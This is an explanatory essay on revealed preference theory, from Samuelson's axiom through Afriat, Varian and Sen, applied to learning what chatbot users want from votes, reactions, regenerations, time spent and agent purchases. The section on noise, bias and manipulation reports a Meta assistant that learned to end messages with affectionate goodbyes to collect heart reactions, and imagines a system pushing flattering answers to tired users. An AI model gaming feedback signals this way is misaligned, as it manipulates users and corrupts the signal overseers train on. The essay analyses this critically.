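# Revealed preference theory and learning what AI users want from their choices

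## What it takes for a choice to show what someone wants

In revealed preference theory, economists infer what people want from what they choose. The American economist Paul Samuelson began it in 1938, hoping to describe how shoppers behave without guessing what goes on in their heads. Companies that run AI systems now make the same kind of inference when they train chatbots on users' thumbs-up clicks and track who comes back, treating both as signs of what people want. A small example shows the assumptions behind this inference.

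### Options, menus and rankings

Suppose a user pastes a job application letter into a chatbot and asks if the letter is ready to send. The chatbot offers three answers. The short answer (S) is one line of advice, to cut the second paragraph. The flattering answer (F) is only praise. The thorough answer (T) lists nine faults with a fix for each.

Each answer is an option, and the user can take only one of the three. The menu is the set of options a person can choose from on one occasion, here {S, F, T}, and the choice is the option they take. Economists use the term choice function for what the user would take from every possible menu, including menus of only two answers.

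The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one option, T, above another, S, whatever T's merits. A preference relation collects all such comparisons over a set of options, using "at least as good as" as the basic comparison. The user strictly prefers T if they consider T at least as good as S but don't consider S at least as good as T. If they consider each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent.

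Economists usually assume that the relation has two properties. Completeness means that for any two options, the person ranks at least one as being at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if T is at least as good as S, and S is at least as good as F, then T is at least as good as F. Completeness fails in one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, where a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The person has not ranked the two, which is different from ranking them as equal. Transitivity fails in another example, where a row of a thousand coffee cups runs from no sugar to 999 grains, with one more grain in each cup. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and ranks them as equal, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

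If a preference over a short list is complete and transitive, we can write it as numbers, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties. These numbers form an ordinal utility function. "Ordinal" means that only their order matters, so T = 3, S = 2, F = 1 describes the same preference as T = 100, S = 2, F = 1.

When the user picks T, T is revealed preferred to S and F, because both were available. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, gives the careful version of this inference, which is that the chosen object is at least as good as everything else in the set. If ties are possible, there are thirteen ways to rank three options, and the choice of T eliminates seven. Without ties, there are six rankings, and the choice leaves two: T, S, F and T, F, S.

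The user's choice of T doesn't show whether they prefer S to F. It also doesn't show how much better T is than the other two, or whether T is any good, since it may be the least bad of three poor answers. Nor does it show that the user would want a list of nine faults tomorrow, about a different letter.

The choice also doesn't show the user's reason for making it. If the user had picked F, it could be because they wanted praise, or because they wanted accurate criticism and wrongly believed the letter was excellent. Choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, and one choice isn't enough to separate them.

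### From preferences to rewards

To act on what it learns about users, an AI system needs that information in a form that training can use, usually a reward function. This is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes or actions, and training pushes the system to make those numbers large. A good reward function is difficult to write by hand, so reward learning estimates one from human behaviour or feedback. The best-known form of reward learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's ratings or comparisons of a model's outputs. A reward function looks like a utility function, but it is usually a stronger claim, because the size of the gaps between its numbers affects what the system does.

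*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating every kind of human feedback as a choice from a menu of options. Sometimes the menu is explicit, as when a person sees two robot movements and picks one, but often it is implicit. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Similarly, a person who demonstrates a route could, in principle, have chosen any other route.

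But nobody observes an implicit menu, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, so the designer has to guess it and may guess wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet in flashy wrapping and a cheaper, dull one that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that this person likes bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase was sensible given what the shopper noticed, and the inference is wrong only because the robot assumed the wrong menu.

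### What an AI system sees of its users

The signals that AI companies collect have the same problem. For each signal, the questions are what else the user could have done and whether anyone recorded those alternatives.

| Signal | What was on the menu | Is the menu on record? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | Either answer, and on some sites "tie" or "both are bad" | Yes, where the company keeps both answers |
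| Thumbs-up or heart | Another reaction or, far more often, no reaction | The buttons are known, but there is no rival answer |
| Request to regenerate | Keeping the answer, rewording the question, leaving, or a new answer sight unseen | Only in part: the new answer did not yet exist |
| Time spent | Stopping at any moment to do anything else | No |
| Return visit | A rival service, a search engine, a friend, or dropping the matter | No |
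| Purchase through an agent | Whatever the agent found and showed, plus refusing or shopping elsewhere | Only in part: a log can hold what the agent showed |

Votes come closest to the textbook case. On Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and presses one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the platform picks the two models, so a vote carries no direct information about models the visitor never saw. The "both are bad" button gives some indication of whether the winner was any good, which the choice of T did not. Arena's data also preserve the menu. One public release used in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) has 135,634 votes with both answers attached. Ordinary products also collect votes, though less regularly. For example, Google occasionally shows users of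 AI Studio, its tool for developers, two responses and asks which they prefer.

A thumbs-up is a different sort of choice, because the user has one answer and can only react to it or not. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart reactions that people leave on its assistant's messages. Each training example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, one answer, and a 1 if the answer got a heart or a 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 0 can mean that the user disliked the answer, liked it well enough, or never leaves reactions. Negative reactions also lack information. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, a punishment means that the person preferred what they had expected the robot to do, but no log contains the answer that a disappointed user expected.

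A user who sees response S and asks for another attempt is choosing their guess about what might come next over S. Some buttons give more information about what the user wants. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, a help page for the college's own chat service, lists "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". A user who selects "More Concise" after seeing response T has at least indicated that they want something shorter.

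Measures based on time may not even show whether a user is satisfied or dissatisfied. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained models to predict whether a user of its social chat characters would reply within ten minutes, reasoning that a reply suggests satisfying content. That is plausible for casual chat, but with the application letter, a quick reply might equally mean that the answer was wrong and the user is trying to correct it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and gives more weight to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are somewhat less ambiguous, but they don't show what alternatives the user had. Someone may come back to a mediocre service out of habit or because they have nothing better.

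Someone who buys through an agent, a program that acts on the user's behalf, pays for a product as Samuelson's shopper did. But the purchase involves at least two menus, the one the user had in mind and the one the agent worked from. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models the difference between them. In its example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the agent, which interprets "economics" more loosely, picks one from a political science journal. The user cannot see how the agent interpreted the request. Other parties may also influence the menu. OpenAI, for example, describes advertising as a way to put relevant options before people who are close to a decision.

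### Three questions about a record of choices

Even with a complete record of someone's choices and the menu for each one, we still have to ask whether the choices are consistent with one another, whether they identify a single preference if they are consistent, and whether that preference is what the person wants on reflection.

Choices are consistent if a single ranking rationalises them, meaning that every observed choice was a best available option under that ranking. Suppose the user takes T from {F, T} but F from {S, F, T}. The first choice puts T above F and the second puts F above T, so no strict ranking fits both. Samuelson's axiom forbids exactly this kind of reversal. No strict ranking fits a longer loop either, such as choosing S over F, F over T, and T over S. But a user who is indifferent between all three answers could make any of these choices, so choices can fail the consistency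 test only if the analyst limits ties in some way.

Consistent choices can still fit several preference rankings. A user might choose T from {S, F, T} and again from {S, T}. The second choice adds no information, and the rankings T, S, F and T, F, S both remain possible. Distinguishing them requires a choice from {S, F}, a menu the system may never have offered. If the user chooses S from it, the data identify the ranking as T, S, F.

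The user's choices do not identify a reward function. Suppose the company considers replacing a model that always gives S with one that gives T half the time and F the other half. If the user's rewards are 10 for T, 9 for S and 0 for F, the new model averages 5 and is clearly worse than the old one. If the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, the average is still 5, but the new model is much better. Both sets of rewards are consistent with every choice the user has made, or could make, between the three answers on their own.

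Suppose a user always picks F from {S, F, T} and S from {S, T}. These choices are consistent and identify one strict ranking, with F first, S second and T last. But the user pasted in the letter to get a job. Asked a week later, after a rejection, the user may well put T first and F last, and may have partly felt that way all along. OpenAI similarly distinguishes liking an answer in the moment from finding it useful over the long term.

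Philosophers call the better-informed ranking a person's ideally considered preferences, meaning those the person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from someone's actual preferences and circumstances. It also records a dispute over what a preference is. Some economists hold that it is only a pattern in choices, and on their view the user who always takes F prefers F. Others hold that it is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. The dispute is of limited importance here, because even someone who defines a preference as a pattern in choices has to decide whether a chatbot should keep telling this user that the letter is wonderful.

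### Noise, bias and manipulation

Suppose the user wants T on reflection, but the log shows F. This can happen in three different ways.

Noise is error that varies from one occasion to the next with no consistent direction. For example, a user might mean to choose T but press the wrong button, or vote after reading only two lines. The same user would probably choose T if given the same menu again, so repeating the choice helps, as does discarding careless responses. *RSI Arena* (2026) counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This rule and other checks left 1,291 of 1,685 votes in ordinary match-ups.

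Bias is error that shifts choices in the same direction each time. It may come from the person or from the frame, which is a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options, that can change the choice without changing what the options are worth to the chooser. More data of the same kind does not remove it. Suppose a system always lists answers in the order F, S, T, and a user always takes the first one listed. Whichever of these answers are available, the user's choices will fit the ranking F, S, T without contradiction, but that ranking only reflects the order of the list. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence against bias. Shuffling the answers would expose this bias, but only someone who already suspected the order would know to try it.

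Manipulation happens when the system that learns from a choice has also steered it towards whatever its training rewards, by influencing the person or changing the menu of options. The system need not intend this. Han and colleagues noticed that people often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began closing its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The users' habit of rewarding a nice goodbye biased the signal before anyone trained on it. A model that produces goodbyes because they bring in hearts has turned that bias into manipulation. In the letter example, a manipulative system might offer F at midnight, when this user is tired and wants comfort, or stop offering T without telling the user.

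Noise, bias and manipulation can all produce the same log entry, F chosen from {S, F, T}. Asking the user again helps with noise, and varying how the options are presented helps with bias. Manipulation is harder to detect because that requires knowing what the user would have chosen if the system had been trained for something else.

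## Samuelson's axiom and its successors for consumers' purchases, 1938 to 1982

Most AI logs don't record the menu of options the user chose from. A shop receipt nearly does, because anyone who knows the day's prices and what the shopper spent can work out every other basket the same money would have bought. Samuelson built his theory on this fact. Over the next four decades, other economists turned the theory into a test that a computer can run on any list of purchases.

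### Demand without utility

Nineteenth-century economists explained purchases by utility, which they took to be an amount of satisfaction. Samuelson opens his 1938 paper, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, with the assumptions that economists had since dropped, such as the idea that utility can be measured. They kept the indifference curve, which joins bundles of goods that a shopper ranks as equal. Its slope is the rate at which the shopper would swap one good for another. They held that people buy the bundle where this rate matches the ratio of the prices.

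Samuelson thought this version was open to the same criticism as the one it replaced. Nobody can directly observe how much tea a shopper would give up for an extra coffee, yet economists still assumed that the amount is smaller when the shopper already has plenty of coffee. Samuelson could see no reason to believe this except that it leads to plausible demand, which is circular if the theory is meant to explain demand. He proposed to start from purchases instead and assume only that they don't contradict each other.

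A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. The cost of bundle x at prices p, written p·x, is each quantity times its price, added up. If a shopper buys x at prices p when a different bundle y would have cost no more, x is revealed preferred to y. Samuelson's axiom, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference or WARP, is that y is then never revealed preferred to x. So if the shopper buys y on some other day, at prices q, x must have been too expensive that day:

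if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y.

Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea. On Monday a coffee costs 2 and a tea costs 1, and the shopper buys two coffees and one tea, written (2,1), for 5. One coffee and two teas, (1,2), would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are switched, and the shopper buys (1,2) for 5, although (2,1) would have cost 4. Monday's purchase implies that the shopper prefers (2,1) to (1,2), and Tuesday's implies the opposite, so the two purchases violate WARP.

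WARP is a weak assumption, but it is enough to derive a law of demand. Suppose the price of tea rises from Monday's 1 to 2, so that Monday's bundle, (2,1), now costs 6, and the shopper is given 6 to spend to make up for the rise. They can still afford (2,1), so if they spend the 6 on a different bundle, that bundle is revealed preferred to (2,1). By WARP, they could not have afforded the new bundle on Monday. If it has c coffees and t teas, then 2c + 2t = 6 at the new prices and 2c + t > 5 at Monday's. Subtracting the second from the first gives t < 1, so if the shopper changes their purchases at all, they buy less tea. The argument doesn't use satisfaction or indifference curves.

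### Cycles that no pair reveals

WARP compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss an inconsistency across three purchases. Suppose the shop also sells juice, and the shopper buys one drink on each of three days. The table gives the price of each drink on each day, with the one they bought in bold.

| Day | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | **2** | 1 | 3 |
| Thursday | 3 | **2** | 1 |
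| Friday | 1 | 3 | **2** |

The shopper spends 2 each day. On Wednesday the shopper buys coffee and could have afforded tea but not juice, so coffee is revealed preferred to tea. On Thursday the shopper buys tea and could have afforded juice but not coffee, so tea is revealed preferred to juice. On Friday the shopper buys juice and could have afforded coffee but not tea, so juice is revealed preferred to coffee. No two of these purchases contradict each other, so WARP holds. But together they place coffee above tea, tea above juice and juice above coffee, which no ranking allows.

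The Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker fixed this in 1950 with his strong axiom, SARP, which rules out cycles of any length. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to a different one, no chain may lead back. Peters and Wakker (1996) credit Houthakker, and before him Jean Ville in 1946, with showing that SARP is necessary and sufficient for demand to come from a preference. *On Gale’s Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (2022) dates the proof to 1966 and credits Marcel Richter, who needed fewer assumptions about the shape of demand. In 1960, David Gale had shown that the two axioms differ even when demand is specified for every set of prices, rather than for a short list like the one above. He constructed such a demand function for three goods that satisfies WARP and violates SARP.

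With only two goods, SARP adds nothing to WARP, because any cycle contains a pair that already violates WARP, as Hugh Rose proved in 1958. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, gives a fairly simple argument for this. Suppose someone buys coffee and tea on three days, and we divide each day's prices by what the shopper spent that day, so that every budget equals 1. If no day is cheaper than another for both drinks, we can order the days so that coffee gets more expensive as tea gets cheaper. We can then average the prices of the two outer days, with weights that make the coffee price the same as on the middle day. The middle day's tea price is either no higher or no lower than the tea price in this average.

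Suppose tea is no dearer on the middle day than at the average of the outer days' prices. Call the middle day's bundle M and the outer days' bundles A and B, and suppose there is a cycle in which M is revealed preferred to A, A to B, and B to M. B cost exactly 1 on its own day and at most 1 on A's day, because A is revealed preferred to it. So B costs at most 1 at any average of those two days' prices, and therefore at most 1 on the middle day. The shopper could have bought B that day, so M is revealed preferred to B. B is also revealed preferred to M, which violates WARP. A similar argument covers the case where tea is no cheaper, and if one day is cheaper than another for both drinks, no averaging is needed.

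Cherchye and colleagues prove that purchases that satisfy WARP always satisfy SARP if and only if, among any three days, one day's prices are all at or below some average of the other two days' prices, or all at or above it. The coffee, tea and juice example fails this condition. Its prices add up to 6 every day, and so does any average of two days' prices, so the remaining day's prices can't all be lower than the average or all be higher. An analyst can check the condition from prices and budgets, without knowing what anyone bought.

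Samuelson had started revealed preference theory to get rid of utility, but Houthakker showed that its full set of consistency conditions is equivalent to having a preference ranking. Samuelson treated the equivalence as a vindication, though one could just as well conclude that he had found a new test for utility theory instead of a replacement. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he remarked that the very name of economics suggests maximising.

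### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's axiom applies to a demand function, which specifies what someone would buy at every possible price and budget. Real records contain only a finite number of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what can be inferred from them.

Suppose there are T purchases, and on occasion i the shopper bought bundle xᵢ at prices pᵢ. In the form that Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, and other recent authors use, Afriat's theorem is that the following are equivalent:

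- Some utility function rationalises the purchases, meaning that each xᵢ was a best affordable bundle, and this function is continuous, always increases when the shopper gets more, and has diminishing returns (in mathematical terms, it is concave).
- There are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ for each purchase, with every λᵢ above zero, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of purchases i and j.
- The purchases satisfy GARP, so there is no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one of the rejected bundles would have cost strictly less than the shopper spent.

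In the inequalities, Uᵢ is the value of bundle i to the shopper, and λⱼ is what one more unit of money would have been worth to them on occasion j. The term pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is how much more bundle i would have cost than bundle j on the day the shopper bought j, and it is negative if i was cheaper. If bundle i would have cost one unit less that day, it must be worth less than bundle j by at least λⱼ, or the shopper should have bought it and spent the change. If it would have cost one unit more, it may be worth up to λⱼ more than bundle j.

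Given such numbers, we can define the utility of any bundle x, bought or not, as the smallest value of Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) across all purchases j. The inequalities guarantee that each bundle xⱼ the shopper bought has utility Uⱼ. Any other bundle they could have afforded on day j cost no more than xⱼ, so its utility is at most Uⱼ, and xⱼ was therefore a best available option.

A cycle makes the inequalities impossible to solve. In the Monday and Tuesday example, each bundle would have cost 1 less than the other on the day the shopper rejected it. So Tuesday's bundle must be worth less than Monday's by at least Monday's λ, and Monday's must be worth less than Tuesday's by at least Tuesday's λ. Both λs are above zero, so each bundle would have to be worth less than the other. A longer cycle leads to the same contradiction, because values never rise along the chain and fall at least once before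 it returns to the first bundle.

The converse is harder to show, but a small example illustrates the method. We change Friday's prices to 3 for coffee, 3 for tea and 2 for juice. The shopper who buys juice on Friday can then afford neither of the other drinks, which breaks the cycle and leaves the order coffee, tea, juice. We give coffee a value of 10 and Wednesday a λ of 1. On Wednesday tea cost 1 less than coffee, so its value can be at most 9, and we set it at 9. On Thursday coffee cost 1 more than tea and is worth 1 more, so Thursday's λ must be at least 1, and we set it at 1. Juice cost 1 less than tea that day, so its value can be at most 8, and we set it at 8. On Friday coffee cost 1 more than juice and is worth 2 more, so Friday's λ must be at least 2.

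The same procedure works for any list of purchases without a cycle. It sorts them so that no bundle is revealed preferred to one above it, then goes down the list, setting each value low enough and each λ high enough to satisfy the inequalities for the purchases already done. A high enough λ always exists because, on the day of each purchase, every bundle further up the list would have cost more than the shopper spent. Otherwise the lower bundle would be revealed preferred to the higher one, contradicting the order. Bundles that form a loop of exact ties share one value.

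### Varian's test

In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Hal Varian (1982) put Afriat's no-cycle condition in the form people now use, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under GARP, if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, directly or through a chain, then xᵢ did not cost strictly less than xⱼ on the day the shopper bought xⱼ. Varian also showed how to test purchases for consistency with utility maximisation, recover preferences from them and forecast demand without assuming a formula for the utility function.

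GARP differs from SARP only in how it treats ties. Suppose coffee and tea both cost 1 all weekend. The shopper buys (2,1) on Saturday and (1,2) on Sunday, spending 3 each time. Each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so the purchases violate both WARP and SARP. But someone who is indifferent between the two bundles could make these purchases. GARP allows them because the bundles cost the same on both days.

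To run the test on a list of purchases:

1. Work out what every bundle on the list would have cost on every day. Put the days in rows and the bundles in columns.
2. In each row, mark every bundle that would have cost no more than the shopper spent that day. These are the direct revealed preferences.
3. Add the chains. If i is revealed preferred to k, and k to j, mark i as revealed preferred to j. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
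4. For every i that is now revealed preferred to some j, go to the row for the day the shopper bought j. If i would have cost strictly less than they spent that day, the list fails GARP. If this never happens, it passes.

The price table for Wednesday to Friday already has the form that step 1 requires, since each bundle is a single drink. Step 2 marks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. Step 3 joins the first two links into coffee over juice. Step 4 finds that on Friday the shopper bought juice for 2 when coffee cost 1, so the list fails. Step 3 is the slowest, and its work grows with the cube of the number of purchases. A list of a thousand purchases takes about a billion simple operations, which a laptop can handle easily.

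The result is a plain pass or fail, although economists have since devised scores for how badly a list fails.

### What a pass does and doesn't identify

If the purchases pass the test, at least one utility function fits them all. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes running tests of this kind on the choices that AI models make. He points out that if a chooser passes, no further test of the same data could show that the chooser is irrational. He also stresses that passing does not show that the chooser's objective is good.

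More than one objective can fit the same purchases. In the example with the new Friday prices, the values 10, 9 and 8 for coffee, tea and juice solve Afriat's inequalities. So do 10, 9 and 0, if Friday's λ is 10. The purchases don't determine how large the gaps between the values are, just as the user's choices among three chatbot answers couldn't.

The test cannot check some properties of the shopper, such as diminishing returns. If any utility function in which more is better fits the purchases, then one with diminishing returns fits them too. Samuelson complained that economists took diminishing returns on faith in their indifference curves, but they are harmless to assume here, and no finite list of purchases at fixed prices could refute them.

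The purchases put bounds on the shopper's preference. Suppose the shopper bought (2,1) on Monday and, on another day when each drink cost 1, bought one coffee and four teas, (1,4), for 5. They have never bought (4,1), but we can place it between these two bundles. It would also have cost 5 on the other day, so they rank it no higher than (1,4). It has more coffee than (2,1) and as much tea, so if more is better, they rank it above (2,1). We can't place (3,3) as precisely. It is better than (2,1) by the same assumption, but it would have cost 6 on the other day, so it could rank above or below (1,4).

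Forecasts are also bounds. After the price of tea rose, the shopper could have bought any amount from none up to the one tea in the old bundle and still been consistent. Recording more purchases tightens these bounds, especially purchases at prices the record doesn't yet cover.

The strength of the evidence from a pass also depends on how easy it was to fail. Crawford and Tian give an example with two budgets in which about 82% of all possible pairs of purchases satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, as long as relative prices keep varying and don't become extreme. To see why, compare how expensive two days were by dividing each price by that day's budget, taking the ratio of the two results for each good, and averaging these ratios over all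 the goods. In every cycle, the shopper could have afforded at least one rejected bundle on a day that was more expensive by this measure than the day they bought it. This is possible only if they tilted their spending towards goods whose prices were relatively low on the more expensive day. With hundreds of goods, there are vastly more ways to spread spending evenly than to tilt it like that, so somebody buying at random would almost never produce a cycle. A long, varied shopping list that passes GARP may therefore be weak evidence that the shopper was maximising anything.

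### What the theorem takes for granted

Afriat's theorem assumes that more is better, or at least that some slightly different bundle is always an improvement. Without this assumption, no set of purchases could fail the theorem's test, because a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles could have bought any of them on any day. The assumption implies that a shopper with money left over could have bought something better.

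Samuelson's axiom also assumes that tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next. The shopper whose Monday and Tuesday purchases seem inconsistent may have stopped liking coffee overnight, and no test on those two receipts can distinguish a change in taste from an inconsistent choice.

Prices and budgets are also harder to obtain than the theory suggests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, had purchase records from a Chinese retailer with more than 400 supermarkets. They still had to group items into "meat" and "vegetables", average the prices within each group by month, and use shelf prices instead of the discounted prices people paid. They set the budget as whatever a customer spent on the two groups that month. These decisions are reasonable, but each one affects which bundles count as affordable, and so which purchases count as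 contradictions.

A budget for meat and vegetables also leaves out everything else the customer bought. Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, showed how much one missing good can change the result, using the same numbers as the Monday and Tuesday example. Suppose the shopper also bought biscuits, two on Monday and one on Tuesday, and nobody recorded their prices. If a biscuit cost 2 on Tuesday, the shopper spent 7 that day, while Monday's drinks and biscuits would have cost 8. The shopper could not have afforded Monday's full basket on Tuesday, so the contradiction disappears, as it does for any Tuesday biscuit price above 1.

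In general, if we know how much of the missing good the shopper bought but not its price, we can suppose a price so high that spending on it far exceeds spending on everything else. GARP can then be violated only among days when the shopper bought the same quantity of the missing good, so if the quantity is different every day, any purchases are consistent. If we know the price but not the quantity, GARP places no restrictions on the purchases. (Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found a counterexample to Varian's proof of this last result and supplied a new proof.) Varian concluded that the usual tests on a few goods show whether the shopper ranks those goods independently of everything else, rather than whether the shopper maximises.

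More information or a further assumption can partly restore the test. In Varian's example, if we know that the shopper spent less than 1 on biscuits on Tuesday, biscuits can't explain the contradiction. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, instead assume that the shopper weighs what they buy against the money they spend. They compare prices rather than bundles. If Monday's bundle would have cost less at Tuesday's prices, Tuesday's prices are revealed preferred to Monday's. The coffee and tea shopper fails this test too, since each day's bundle would have been cheaper at the other day's prices. But the test requires a stable trade-off between drinks and money, and a shopper whose income or other expenses changed overnight might not have one.

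Data on an AI user's choices lack nearly all of this. Most chatbot users pay nothing or a flat monthly fee, so individual answers have no prices to compare. More is not always better either. The user with the job application letter might be glad to hear about nine faults but overwhelmed by thirty, and an answer twice as long can easily be worse. A user's tastes may also change during a conversation, because reading a thorough critique can teach them what to look for in the next one.

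Time is the nearest substitute for money, since a thorough answer takes longer to read than a short one. But a log of minutes in a chatbot leaves out everything else the user could have done that day, and the company doesn't know how much of these missing goods the user had or what they were worth. Varian's remedy, a small upper limit on spending on the missing good, won't work for someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day and does other things the rest of the time.

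Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) fits purchases through an AI agent better than votes between two answers, because purchases have prices and the agent can log the ones it showed the user. But the log usually won't include the user's budget or what they bought elsewhere. A vote has a recorded menu but no prices, so only a version of WARP for plain lists of options can apply to it.

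## Choices from any list of options, and Sen's objections, 1954 to 1993

The version of revealed preference theory that fits votes between chatbot answers needs only lists of options and a record of what the person chose from each. Economists had developed most of it by 1971. The Indian economist Amartya Sen, who had helped develop it, then became its best-known critic.

### Alpha, beta and WARP

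Let C(A) be the set of options a person is willing to take from menu A. It usually contains one option, or several if the person would take any of them. It always contains at least one, so if a user can decline every other option, the menu must include "none of these".

Sen's property alpha goes back to a 1954 paper by the American statistician Herman Chernoff. Under alpha, someone who takes an option from a menu also takes it from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, with ∈ for "is in" and ⊆ for "is part of":

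if x ∈ C(B) and x ∈ A ⊆ B, then x ∈ C(A).

A user who takes T, the thorough answer, from {S, F, T} therefore also takes T from {F, T}, where the only option removed is S, which they had already passed over. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) describe this as the weakest of the standard consistency conditions and highly plausible at first sight.

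Property beta is about ties. If someone would take either of two options from a menu, then from any larger menu they take both or neither:

if x, y ∈ C(A) and A ⊆ B, then x ∈ C(B) exactly when y ∈ C(B).

Suppose a user would accept either S or T, and the system adds T+, which is T with a typo corrected. The user now accepts S or T+, but not T. This violates beta, because the user accepted both S and T from the smaller menu but only S of the two from the larger one. A likely explanation is that the user couldn't compare S and T, rather than ranking them as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's small improvement argument, which distinguishes the two cases. If two answers are equally good, a small improvement to one should make the person prefer it. If it doesn't, the person couldn't compare them. A user who presses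 Arena's "tie" button could mean that the answers are equally good or that they can't compare them.

WARP for lists also has to allow for ties. It requires that if someone takes x from a menu containing y, they also take x whenever they take y from a menu containing x. If the menus include every pair, this is equivalent to alpha and beta together. To derive WARP from alpha and beta, suppose the person takes x from one menu and y from another, and both menus contain both options. By alpha, they would take either one from {x, y}. By beta, they take both or neither from the second menu, and since they take y there, they also take x. If people can pick only one option from each menu, beta never applies, and alpha alone is equivalent to WARP.

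### Why menus of two and three are enough

Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Sen in 1971 showed that, if we know what a person would take from every finite menu, a single complete and transitive preference rationalises the choices if and only if they satisfy WARP. "Rationalises" here means that the person is willing to take exactly the best options on each menu, including any that tie. Schenone (2023) calls this equivalence a foundational result in economic theory.

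The easy direction is that someone who always takes the best options satisfies WARP. If x is at least as good as y, then x is among the best options on any menu that contains x and where y is among the best.

For the other direction, we build the ranking from pairs. We count x as at least as good as y if the person takes x from {x, y}. The ranking is complete because they take something from every pair, but guaranteeing that it is transitive also requires menus of three. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. The person takes something from {x, y, z}. If they take z, then by WARP they also take y, because they took y from {y, z}. If they take y, then by WARP they also take x, because they took x from {x, y}. So they take x in every case, and by alpha they also take x from {x, z}, which makes x at least as good as z.

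Only one ranking fits a person's choices from pairs, and their choices from larger menus add nothing to it. If someone takes an option from a menu of ten, then by alpha they would also take it from a pair with any of the other nine, so their choices from pairs already show that it is best or tied for best.

Once we know the choices from every menu of two or three options, WARP therefore rules out cycles of any length, and SARP adds nothing. This doesn't hold for shopping, as Gale's example showed, because prices never produce a menu of exactly three bundles. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) point out that Arrow and Sen assumed every finite menu can occur. For records with gaps, the exact test is the congruence axiom, which Marcel Richter published in 1966. The axiom says that if a chain of choices leads from x to y, the person never takes y and leaves x when both are on the menu. GARP is the corresponding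 test for purchases.

### What votes between two answers can test

Records of AI users' choices have large gaps because most of the menus contain only two answers. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with a reward model for pairs of answers and treats comparisons of larger sets as a variant.

Suppose a system shows a user each pair of the answers S, F and T once, and the user picks S over F, F over T, and T over S. No picks from these pairs could violate WARP, because a violation requires the user to pick one option over another from one menu and reverse that choice in a second menu, and each pair appears only once. The only inconsistency such data can contain is a cycle, which this user has produced. If the system then offers all three answers together, any pick will violate alpha, because each answer lost to another in a pair.

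The cycle test is easy to pass when there are only three answers to compare. There are eight ways to choose from the three pairs, and only two are cycles, so a user who picks at random passes 75% of the time. A random user passes 37.5% of the time with four answers (24 of 64 possible combinations of choices) and about 12% of the time with five.

Adding the menu {S, F, T} lowers the random user's chance of passing the whole test from 75% to 25%, because if the pairs produce a ranking, only one of the three possible picks agrees with it. Repeating one of the pairs instead would lower the chance only to 37.5%. Repeating all three would lower it to about 9%, and would also give some idea of how often the user's picks change for no reason. A larger menu can't separate these random changes from effects of the menu itself, such as a decoy that makes a similar option look better.

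Asking the user to rank all three answers at once gives three comparisons from one question, but those comparisons can't form a cycle, so they can't test whether the user's preferences are cyclic.

A single vote on Arena compares two answers to one prompt, so it can't be inconsistent on its own. Pooling votes from different users can produce cycles even when every user is consistent. Suppose one user ranks the answers S, F, T, another F, T, S, and a third T, S, F. Two of the three users prefer S to F, two prefer F to T, and two prefer T to S. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, note that consistency conditions on choice have led to serious problems in the theory of group choice, the best-known example being Arrow's impossibility theorem.

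### The last apple

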